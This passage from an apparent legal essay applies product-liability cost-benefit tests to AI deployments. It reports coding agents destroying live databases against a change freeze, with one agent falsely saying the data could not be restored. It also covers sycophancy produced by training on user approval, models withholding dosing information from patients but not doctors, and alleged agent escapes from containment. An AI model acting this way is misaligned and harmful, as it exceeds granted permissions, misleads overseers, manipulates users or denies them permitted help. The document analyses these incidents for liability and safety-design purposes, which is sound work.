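| Automatic interaction check | $400,000 | 3 | $1,500,000 | Yes |
| Pharmacist review of every refill | $4,000,000 | 3.9 | $1,950,000 | No |
| A safer model | $250,000 | 0.4 | $200,000 | No |

The interaction check is a reasonable alternative design, so the assistant is defective without it. Pharmacist review prevents the most injuries, but costs about twice what it saves. The safer model helps little because it still has no access to the patient's record, though it might ask about other medicines more often, and some patients would remember to mention the right one. The reasonable alternative design is therefore a change to the deployment, and a claim against the developer would lack this element, which most courts look for.

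The check will also sometimes raise a false alarm and delay a refill that a patient needs. If these delays caused one serious injury every two years, the annual benefit would fall by $250,000, to $1.25 million, which is still about three times the cost. The check would stop being worthwhile only if false alarms caused more than 2.2 serious injuries a year.

The order of comparison also matters, because a court that has already found the check to be required should ask what the other changes would add to it. Replacing the check with pharmacist review would cost a further $3.6 million and prevent 0.9 more injuries, or $4 million per injury prevented. If the safer model prevents one in ten of the remaining injuries, adding it to the check would prevent 0.1 injuries for $250,000, or $2.5 million per injury prevented. Both are poor value when an injury costs $500,000.

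With these figures, the safer model becomes worth adding to the check when injuries are serious enough to cost more than $2.5 million each. Above about $4.2 million, the best design is pharmacist review alone, because it leaves almost no injuries for the safer model to prevent. US federal agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so a jury that valued deaths similarly could find that the pharmacy should have used its pharmacists. The result that the developer need not supply a safer model therefore holds below $2.5 million and above about $4.2 million, but not in between.

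Real litigants would dispute every number here, especially how many injuries each alternative would have prevented. The calculation is still useful because it shows what they would be disputing. The patient could best argue against the developer with evidence that a better model prevents many more than 0.4 injuries. The developer would respond by showing how much the missing record limited any model.

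### Instructions, permissions and human checks

The same reasoning applies to each part of a deployment, though the costs fall in different places.

Rewriting an instruction costs almost nothing, but following the new one may not be cheap. If the software firm had told the assistant to refer doubtful refills to a pharmacist, the main cost would have been the pharmacists' time. If pharmacists reviewed 20,000 refills a year at $4 each, the rate used in the table, the change would cost $80,000 a year. It would pay for itself by preventing one injury every six years.

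A different instruction is also unusually easy to test. A plaintiff who proposes a stronger car roof may have to build one and crash it. A software expert can run the logged requests through the same assistant with a revised prompt and count how many dangerous refills still go through. This test requires the logs and the original version of the model, which may no longer exist by the time of the lawsuit. It also can't show how patients would have responded to a referral.

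The expert's report would then concern a safety feature that the firm left out, which courts already treat as a design question. In *Kim v. Toyota*, a family argued that stability control would have prevented the crash of a 2005 Tundra pickup and that its benefits justified including it. The jury sided with Toyota. The California Supreme Court held that evidence of what other manufacturers do can be admissible, depending on its purpose, but that following industry custom is not a defence in itself. A software firm could therefore show that rival refill assistants had no interaction check either, but a jury might decide that all the products were defective.

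The clearest examples so far involve permissions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for customers. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

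The model's soundness is doubtful in this case, since the agent disobeyed a direct order, but the design claim against Replit doesn't depend on it. The freeze was an instruction, and an agent follows instructions only most of the time. With separate test and live databases, the agent could have made the same mistake and destroyed only test data. Separating them was feasible, since Replit did so soon afterwards, and it left the product's purpose intact. *Databricks Integration is Now Available with Replit* (Cortright, 2026) advertises this kind of separation, with preview environments that keep test data away from a customer's live business data.

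But a plaintiff might not be able to rely on Replit's response. In federal courts, plaintiffs can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the defendant denies this. California's courts let plaintiffs make more use of such evidence in strict-liability cases. Lemkin would also have had trouble suing in tort, since he wasn't physically injured and got his data back.

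Similar accidents have happened since. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was running on Claude Opus for a startup called PocketOS. The agent found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. Smith's account is a post on a community blog, so these technical details are less certain than the deletion. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a July 2026 report in the Russian trade press, describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a live environment for a test one. Backups saved only some of the data, and the report drew a lesson about the consequences of unrestricted permissions.

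These incidents make it harder for a firm to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A firm that gave an agent full access to live data in late 2026 could not say, as it could have in 2024, that few people had seen an agent delete a database. The incidents also involved different models and tools, which suggests that narrowing access is a more reliable fix than improving the model alone.

But the narrowest access isn't always the reasonable alternative. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) announces a tool from the database company Supabase that lets coding agents search a customer's logs without being able to change them. That is enough access for an agent that only has to spot problems. An agent that repairs a database has to be able to write to it, so its reasonable alternative might be a restorable backup and a person's approval before any deletion. The refill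 assistant likewise needs to be able to submit refills, and the question is whether it should have been able to submit them without a check first.

Human checks are usually the most expensive alternative, and their benefits are the easiest to overestimate. At $60 an hour, $4 buys four minutes of a pharmacist's time. A pharmacy could cut the cost by giving each refill twenty seconds, but a reviewer who approves thousands of harmless refills at that speed will miss some of the dangerous ones, and the estimate of 3.9 injuries prevented would no longer be realistic. Review works better when something else selects the cases. Suppose the automatic check blocks the worst combinations and sends 20,000 doubtful refills to a pharmacist for $80,000 a year. If this cut the remaining expected injuries from one to one half, it would save $250,000. So a jury could decide that a pharmacist need not review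 every refill and still find the assistant defective because no one reviews the doubtful ones.

### When the cautious design does harm

In medicine, much harm comes from what an adviser leaves out, so an assistant does not always become safer by doing or disclosing less. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, experts rate both the harm from inappropriate actions and the harm from omitting appropriate ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports the benchmark's current results, which cover 1,100 tasks, 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools. Up to 24.6% of cases involved recommendations with the potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

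Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, studied whether models withhold information they have. Its 60 clinical scenarios are almost all written so that the medically correct answer conflicts with a model's likely caution. Gringras, a physician, ran each scenario ten times on each of six models, for 3,600 responses. He scored harm from omission on a scale of 0 to 4 and harm from wrong or dangerous statements on a scale of 0 to 3. Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 matched pairs, in which a patient and a doctor ask about essentially the same case.

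In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) every day for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, a new one isn't available for six weeks, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked for a schedule for reducing the dose, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five graded responses, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, the model gave a schedule all five times.

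Across the pairs, five models left out more for patients than for doctors, by an average of 0.38 points. (Gringras excluded a sixth, GPT-5.2, because it often returned blank answers to doctors.) In a more detailed count, on the actions most likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a dosing schedule, the models did what the physician's checklist required 82% of the time for doctors and 69% for patients. On other actions, the rates were about equal.

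The size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Opus scored the responses in the main analysis, including its own. Scores from an independent model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed a smaller average gap of 0.22 points, mostly from Llama 4, and almost no gap for Opus. Scores from two other judges showed gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paired questions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and the scenarios do not represent ordinary use. The data did not support Gringras's prediction that models with more safety training would show larger gaps.

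Gringras (2026) argues in *Defensive AI* that the safety measures AI companies adopt to avoid lawsuits also expose them to lawsuits. A company trains its model to disclose less so that it makes fewer errors, but this creates a different liability, for harm to people who needed the information. If a court treats the chatbot as a service, he would rely on the rule that someone who chooses to help must do so with reasonable care. A vague, reassuring answer can leave a user worse off than no answer because it removes the worry that would have sent them to a doctor. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, he would claim a design defect, citing *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed.

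Plaintiffs bringing a design claim normally struggle to prove that a safer alternative was possible, but Gringras argues that here the alternative is already running in the same product, since the model gives fuller answers to doctors. That would settle whether the alternative is feasible, and probably most of the question of what it would cost.

*IatroBench* doesn't establish how serious the disadvantages of giving patients dosing schedules are. A psychiatrist who receives a schedule can examine the patient, adjust the dose and intervene if something goes wrong, while a patient alone at home can't. Even the benchmark's reference answer treats ten days as too short to reduce the dose safely. To win under the risk-utility test, the patient would need evidence that giving such schedules to patients prevents more harm than it causes, and *IatroBench* measured the content of answers, not what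 happened to anyone who followed them. Gringras also describes the withholding as deterministic and systematic, which is a stronger claim than his results support. His argument is most persuasive for information that carries little risk whoever receives it, such as the fact that a set of symptoms needs an urgent scan.

The argument applies to integrators too. A software firm worried about lawsuits might instruct its refill assistant never to discuss drug interactions and to tell patients to consult a professional. The assistant would then give no wrong advice about interactions, but the patient in the refill case would still be injured. If the underlying model can explain a dangerous combination when asked, a lawyer could show the jury the answer that the firm's instruction suppressed.

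## How would risk-utility reasoning treat a misaligned objective?

In the refill example, each proposed alternative adds a check or replaces the model, but a claimant can also challenge the system's goal. A misaligned objective is a goal that rewards behaviour its author did not want. An integrator or deployer may write it into the instructions, a developer may create it through the scoring used in training, or it may develop in training without anyone choosing it. The origin matters because a sound model can follow a bad instruction, whereas a bad goal in the weights usually takes the model outside its specification and makes the developer the obvious defendant.

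### Goals that a company writes down

The refill assistant's instruction to complete refills without referring customers to a pharmacist is a simple case. The alternative design only requires rewriting that one sentence, and any pharmacist could have foreseen the risk.

A training score is harder to judge than a written instruction. Suppose the software firm also trains the assistant on a score, with one point for a completed refill, none for a referral, and minus 1,000 points for an injury. If the 4 injuries a year all come from 20,000 doubtful refills, each of those refills has a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring someone, so even this large penalty averages only 0.2 points per doubtful refill. Completing one still scores 0.8 points more on average than a referral, so the assistant learns to complete all of them. The penalty would have to exceed 5,000 points to change that. The patient's lawyers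 would probably instead propose a fixed rule against completing a refill with an unresolved drug interaction, which would work without anyone estimating the odds.

A firm may also build a system to keep people using it. Courts have dealt with this objective mostly in social media cases, where plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits allege that the platforms harmed children's mental health. The companies' main defence has been Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields them from liability for what other people post. In *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the strict product-liability claims but let negligence claims about the platforms' design go ahead. In November 2025 the court again rejected the Section 230 argument and refused to end the cases before trial. It sent three of them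 to trial as test cases, the first due to start on 27 January 2026 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes that a jury has now applied product-liability logic to algorithmic design. The verdict is a finding, not just an allegation, but it doesn't bind anyone outside that case. In August, lawyers were still arguing over whether to combine the second and third Los Angeles trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

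Other results from 2026 are weaker evidence that engagement-maximising design is defective. In February, a Santa Clara County judge said in a tentative ruling that TikTok should face California's claims about addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). In the states' federal case against Meta, the judge mostly denied both sides' requests to win without a trial and planned an advisory jury trial for August (Law360, *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, which ended their claims without establishing that the design was defective.

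If a court weighs the risks and benefits of an engagement objective, the company may struggle to show the benefits. Under the Restatement's commentary on section 2, courts do not count the effect of liability on corporate earnings, so the company has to show that users gain from longer sessions. Time spent is poor evidence of a benefit when the complaint is that users find it hard to stop.

### The GPT-4o update

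Developers don't write down most of what a model learns to pursue. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, several scoring rules called reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals developers use and how much weight each one gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this can go wrong.

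On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes meant to improve the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

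Changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. Two separate changes each move 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to feedback.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (before) | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
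| 15% (either change alone) | 0.725 | 0.645 | Candid |
| 30% (both changes) | 0.65 | 0.69 | Flattering |

The preference flips once feedback has more than 25% of the weight. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

When OpenAI tested the combined model, the automated evaluations of behaviour were positive, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

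By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

For the risk-utility test, the most useful description of the design is the mix of reward signals plus the decision to release the resulting model. People at OpenAI chose both, and there should be records of when and why, whereas nobody chose the network's individual weights. A design defect also fits better than a manufacturing defect because OpenAI shipped the same model it had trained and tested, even though the company says the model behaved in ways it did not intend and its published Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

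A plaintiff could offer the earlier version as the alternative design, since it had been serving users until the update. The federal rule against using later safety improvements as proof of a defect wouldn't bar this evidence, because the earlier version predates the update and the plaintiff could point to it without mentioning the rollback.

OpenAI could reply that rolling back the update sacrificed its other improvements. The plaintiff might then propose releasing the update without the thumbs-up signal. This alternative is less burdensome but less certain to work, because OpenAI offered only an early assessment of how the changes combined and did not say that removing one would have fixed the problem. The revised system prompt was less burdensome still, since the company wrote it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, also promised training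 changes to steer the model away from flattery.

Sycophancy was clearly a foreseeable risk, since OpenAI acknowledges having discussed it for a while. It is less clear that the company could foresee serious injury. It says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The strongest argument for liability is probably that holding the update for a few weeks to measure sycophancy would only have delayed some modest improvements, while releasing it risked giving bad advice to some of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI gives no evidence of how many people the update injured, and anyone suing would need to show that they would not have been injured without the four or five days of changed behaviour.

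### The ChatGPT cases in California

The main test of these arguments is a group of twelve lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court. Judge Stephen Murphy brought them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. One is the suit that the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager, filed in August 2025. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed it. Murphy found the cases complex enough to manage together and paused them until a coordination judge took over. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

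Lawyers told the court in July that the roughly two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out strict product liability. The families say it is a product with defective design choices. Plaintiffs have prepared for either ruling. In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, the plaintiff pleads defective design and failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence.

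The families' lawyers described the alleged defects in a memorandum filed in the San Francisco Superior Court coordination proceeding. None of these allegations has gone to trial yet. The alternatives and costs in the table are suggestions of what the parties might argue.

| Alleged defect | Possible alternative | Main cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details | Memory off by default, or off in conversations about distress | Users have to repeat themselves |
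| Human-like mannerisms | A plainer default style | Many people like the warmth, and some may benefit from it |
| Heightened sycophancy | Less weight on user approval in training | Lower user ratings |
| Insistence on continuing the conversation | No such prompts | Little, for users |
| Availability at all hours | Limits on session length | Someone in distress at night may have nobody else to talk to |

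The strongest claims are about sycophancy and prompts to keep talking, because alternative designs preserve most of what people use a chatbot for. The objection seems much weaker for round-the-clock availability, which is one of the product's main benefits.

The sycophancy rollback does not help every plaintiff. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. OpenAI restored a version from before the update, and he had also been using a pre-update version, so his parents can't offer the restored one as the safer alternative. They would need to show that a still earlier model, a different training mix or a rule for conversations about suicide would have been safer.

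OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to TechSpot, it blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and argues that he broke terms of service that prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. But product makers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI says it tests its models' answers to questions about suicide, which makes it harder to argue that such questions were unforeseeable. OpenAI published this account three weeks after Raine's death, so his parents would still need evidence of what it was testing before he died.

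MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's further claim that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A jury might see that as a safety measure that worked as designed, but it also suggests that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger. If so, the company could have ended the conversation or alerted someone without first building a way to detect the risk. The remaining drawbacks would be false alarms, loss of privacy, and harm to people who open up to a chatbot and find that it cuts them off. These are serious, and neither side's number is enough to show how they compare with the benefit.

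Foreseeability is easier to prove in later cases. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, a year after the sycophancy update. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. By then OpenAI had publicly linked sycophancy to mental-health risks and emotional over-reliance.

Courts may also have to separate an objective from the words it produces. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the 2025 Character.AI decision, in which the judge treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Habib's father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared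 32 times in his son's conversations over three sessions. A discussion of Greek philosophy looks like expression, but a trained tendency to agree with the user and return to whatever holds their attention looks much more like design, because it operates whatever the topic.

Google argues the opposite in another case, where a father blames its chatbot for his son's suicide. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), the company says that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suited to product liability claims. That is a good objection to treating each answer as a product, but a reward signal is fixed before anyone uses the chatbot.

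State officials have mostly taken a different approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Their main claim doesn't require them to show an alternative design, because whether a company described its product truthfully is a separate question from whether the product is safe.

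### Goals that nobody chose

Models sometimes develop tendencies that no one asked for or meant to reward. For example, a model trained to finish difficult tasks may learn to get around obstacles instead of reporting them, including obstacles engineers added for safety.

Four advocacy organisations make allegations of this kind against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped supposedly protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover the breach. They also cite press reports of one agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

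It isn't always clear whether a goal emerged by itself. Hilbert's account of a security evaluation, which appears to concern the same July incident, includes an operator who disabled the model's safety controls and told it only to score well. On that account, the operator set the objective. Lawyers will probably fight over whether an objective emerged or was assigned, because a plaintiff who can point to a bad instruction can also propose a better one.

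When there is no such instruction or signal, the design is the whole training process, and neither the plaintiff nor the developer may know what to change in it. The plaintiff might then have nothing to propose except more testing, which isn't a different version of the product. Testing also prevents harm only if the developer acts on the results.

A reasonable developer would weigh the cost of more testing against the harm it could prevent. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. If the chance is the same and independent in each task, the probability of seeing at least one attempt in n tests is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, that is about 10%, so the developer would probably miss it. With 300,000 tests, it is about 95%. If each test cost $2, the larger programme would cost $600,000. That looks cheap if customers run 10 million tasks a day, because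 the agent would then make about 100 dangerous attempts every day. However, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and testing will not reveal a tendency that appears only in situations nobody thought to include.

A plaintiff has two better arguments than a design-defect claim that the developer should have run more tests. One is that the developer was negligent in releasing the agent without reasonable testing. This claim doesn't require an alternative design in the Restatement's sense, but the plaintiff must still show that testing would have led the developer to prevent the harm. The other is to propose an alternative design outside the model. If an agent tried to leave its test environment, for example, the plaintiff could propose cutting that environment off from the internet or sending an alert when the agent leaves. These changes to permissions and monitoring can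 have a large benefit even if the developer never finds out why the agent tried to leave.

This reply works less well when the dangerous tendency shows up in ordinary conversation, where there is no network connection to cut. The developer might then have only an earlier model to offer as a safer version, and that model may also lack much of the new one's ability. A jury would have to decide whether the earlier model is a worse version of the same product or a different product.

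### Two estimates of a catastrophe

The risk-utility test works best when there are enough accidents to estimate how often they occur. A pharmacy can estimate its error rate from millions of refills, but nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to estimate how often they happen.

Suppose a developer could eliminate the risk of an accident killing 10,000 people by spending $100 million on stronger containment for a new model. At $10 million per death, the loss L is $100 billion. Two experts give the jury different estimates of P, the yearly probability of the accident without the containment.

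| Expert's estimate of P | P × L | Is $100 million of containment worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes |

Neither expert has to be dishonest or careless for their estimates to differ by a factor of 100, and that difference decides the case.

One response is to calculate how large P must be for the containment to be worth its cost, which is $100 million divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 1,000. Jurors then have to decide only whether the risk exceeds that threshold, which is easier than choosing an exact figure. They can find the containment justified without believing the more pessimistic expert. If they give that expert a probability c of being right and the other expert the rest, the average risk is 0.0001 + 0.0099c. It reaches 1 in 1,000 when c is 1 in 11, so even a fairly small chance that the pessimist is right justifies the precaution.

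This also shows why averaging experts' estimates is dangerous. If a third expert put P at 1 in 2, and jurors gave that expert only a 1% chance of being right, the estimate would still add $500 million to the expected loss and outweigh everything else they heard. A judge would therefore need to exclude estimates that rest on little more than intuition.

Near misses can make the estimates less arbitrary. Suppose a developer counts 20 escapes from containment by its agents each year, and experts think that one escape in 20,000 would cause a disaster. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000. The experts' figure is still a guess, but the number of escapes is based on evidence, and better monitoring would make it more accurate. The thousands of "loss of control" events that the advocacy organisations say companies have been investigating might eventually be used this way, if a court obtained reliable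 records of them.

The burden of proof may still decide the case. An unresolved disagreement between the experts favours the developer in most states, but it favours the plaintiff in California, where instruction 1204 shifts the burden. Jurors should judge the 1 in 10,000 estimate by what the developer could know when it released the model. That will be hard after 10,000 people have died, because the estimate will then sound foolish.

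A more basic difficulty is that a developer can't pay more than it has. If the developer in this example could pay at most $20 billion, its expected liability from a 1 in 1,000 risk would be $20 million a year, well below the $100 million cost of the precaution. Liability after the event would not give it enough reason to act, even if every court applied the formula perfectly. Claims for earlier intervention are therefore important, and the advocacy organisations are asking for a court order rather than damages. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Courts have traditionally been able to order a defendant to stop a public nuisance before it injures anyone else. Neither suit has established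 that the danger is as large as alleged.

### When the person at risk is not the user

Users get most of the direct benefits of a chatbot, but other people may bear some of the risk. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate has a case in the coordinated California group, and a related case is in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case in favor of the state one (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). His ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and did not address ChatGPT's design.

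A simple sum of costs and benefits can be unfair to bystanders, who get none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk. Suppose a more flattering chatbot gives each of 100 million users an extra 10 cents' worth of enjoyment a year, for a total of $10 million, and its flattery contributes to the death of one bystander every two years. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is $5 million a year, so the flattering version comes out ahead.

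The $10 million figure needs checking first. The comparison is with a less flattering chatbot, not with no chatbot, so help with homework, programming and medical questions counts only if the change would reduce it. A thumbs-up also isn't good evidence of lasting benefit, because someone may enjoy having a delusion confirmed and be worse off for it. Once the parties exclude benefits that both versions provide and those that users would not endorse later, the advantage of flattery may be very small.

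The law also gives bystanders more protection than the formula suggests. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue in strict product liability and reasoned that they may deserve greater protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose another. Under instruction 1204, jurors weigh the gravity of the harm against the design's benefits without having to put a dollar value on either. They could reasonably decide that a hundred million small pleasures don't justify a stranger's death, though the instruction doesn't require them to.

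The developer will have a stronger argument about foreseeability. Another plaintiff claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a good answer to a claim that the company should have identified him, but it is less convincing against a design claim, which requires only that the company could foresee that some users would be angry or delusional and that a model rewarded for agreeing with people would sometimes agree with them. It would be difficult to call that kind of harm unforeseeable after May 2025, when OpenAI itself described an update that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

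## Can warnings and documentation shift fault from the developer to the deployer?

A developer that foresees a danger can sometimes warn its customers instead of redesigning its model. If a customer ignores the warning and someone is hurt, the developer will argue that the customer is at fault. Whether that argument works depends on how clear the warning was and on whether the developer could reasonably expect the customer to act on it.

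Section 2(c) of the Restatement, which defines a warning defect, sets a loose standard, because almost any accident looks avoidable with one more sentence on the label. Henderson and Twerski have proposed requiring plaintiffs to identify a "reasonable alternative warning", just as they identify an alternative design. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, finds their case persuasive. The refill patient's lawyers could easily meet this requirement by proposing a warning to integrators that the model can't detect a drug interaction unless the application supplies the patient's other medicines. It is harder to say whether the developer also had to make sure the patient knew this.

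### When a supplier can rely on a middleman

In general, every firm that distributes a product has a duty to warn about dangers it knows of or should know of. Some suppliers have no practical way to reach the product's end users, so courts let them rely on someone else to warn them in some situations.

| Doctrine | When the supplier need not warn the end user | Does it fit the refill assistant? |
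|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary | The maker of a drug or medical device has adequately warned the doctor who prescribes it | Poorly, since no clinician reviewed the refill |
| Sophisticated user | The injured person knew of the danger, or should have known from training or experience | No, because the patient has no such training |
| Bulk supplier | The material is not inherently dangerous, a sophisticated buyer purchases it in bulk and substantially changes it, and the supplier has a limited role in the finished product | Only in part, since the developer still runs the model |
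| Sophisticated intermediary | The supplier warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger, and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users | Best of the four, if the reliance was reasonable |

The learned-intermediary rule depends on a doctor who knows the patient and decides whether a drug is suitable. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* traces the rule state by state, including Arizona's adoption of it in a 2016 prescription-drug case. According to the American Law Institute, Utah's highest court has extended the rule beyond medicine to manufacturers that had warned a product's purchaser but not a passenger.

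An integrator is a poor substitute for the doctor because it never assesses individual patients. The refill assistant also creates a problem for the drug's maker, which relied on a doctor or pharmacist to pass on its interaction warnings. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes in *A New Intermediary* that some medical AI tools let patients avoid speaking to a physician altogether.

The sophisticated-user defence concerns what the injured person knew. The California Supreme Court applied it in 2008 to a highly trained air-conditioning technician who had worked with a common refrigerant.

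The bulk-supplier doctrine covers raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a California appeal court held that a silicone supplier had no duty to warn people who received breast implants, even though it knew how the implant maker was using its silicone. A developer is closest to this position when it publishes a model's weights and another firm downloads and retrains them. A developer that sells access through an interface, by contrast, keeps the model on its own servers and processes every request. The integrator adds instructions and tools but doesn't change the model, so it's doubtful that two of the doctrine's four conditions are met.

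The last doctrine, that of the sophisticated intermediary, is the most promising for developers. The leading California decision is the state supreme court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman, handled Johns-Manville pipes that carried no warning and later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn because Johns-Manville had known of the health hazards since the 1930s. The court disagreed and upheld the jury's verdict against Special Electric. Selling to a knowledgeable buyer does not always protect a supplier, because the supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people downstream. Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated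 Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) suggests that the ruling could apply to many types of component supplier, which could plausibly include model developers.

Whether the developer's reliance on the deployer was reasonable depends on three factors, including how serious the danger is. A wrong prescription refill can kill, so the developer may need to do more than publish a document, for example by asking pharmacy customers what they tell patients.

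Another factor is how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on. The software firm has its own legal duty to warn, and a supplier can usually presume that others will do their duty. But the court also recognised that a manufacturer may hold back a warning that makes its product less attractive. The software firm was selling an assistant that kept refills away from pharmacists, and a prominent notice that nobody had checked for drug interactions would have made it harder to sell.

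The last factor is whether the supplier could have warned users directly. An asbestos broker can't label someone else's pipe, but a model produces the words that the patient reads, so its developer could train it to mention that it hasn't checked for interactions. This weakens the developer's position, though if the model volunteered a caveat on every subject, people would ignore them.

A supplier also can't ignore known facts that show a substantial risk the buyer won't warn. In the refill case, the instruction not to refer customers to a pharmacist passed through the developer's servers with every request. The developer would reply that no employee read it and that it had promised its customers privacy. Since courts judge the buyer's reliability by what a reasonable supplier would have known, the dispute would probably be about how much monitoring a reasonable developer does.

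### What developers tell integrators

Developers publish system cards (also called model cards) that report how they tested a model, usage policies that set rules for customers, and guides to building with the model. Anthropic's documents are a current example.

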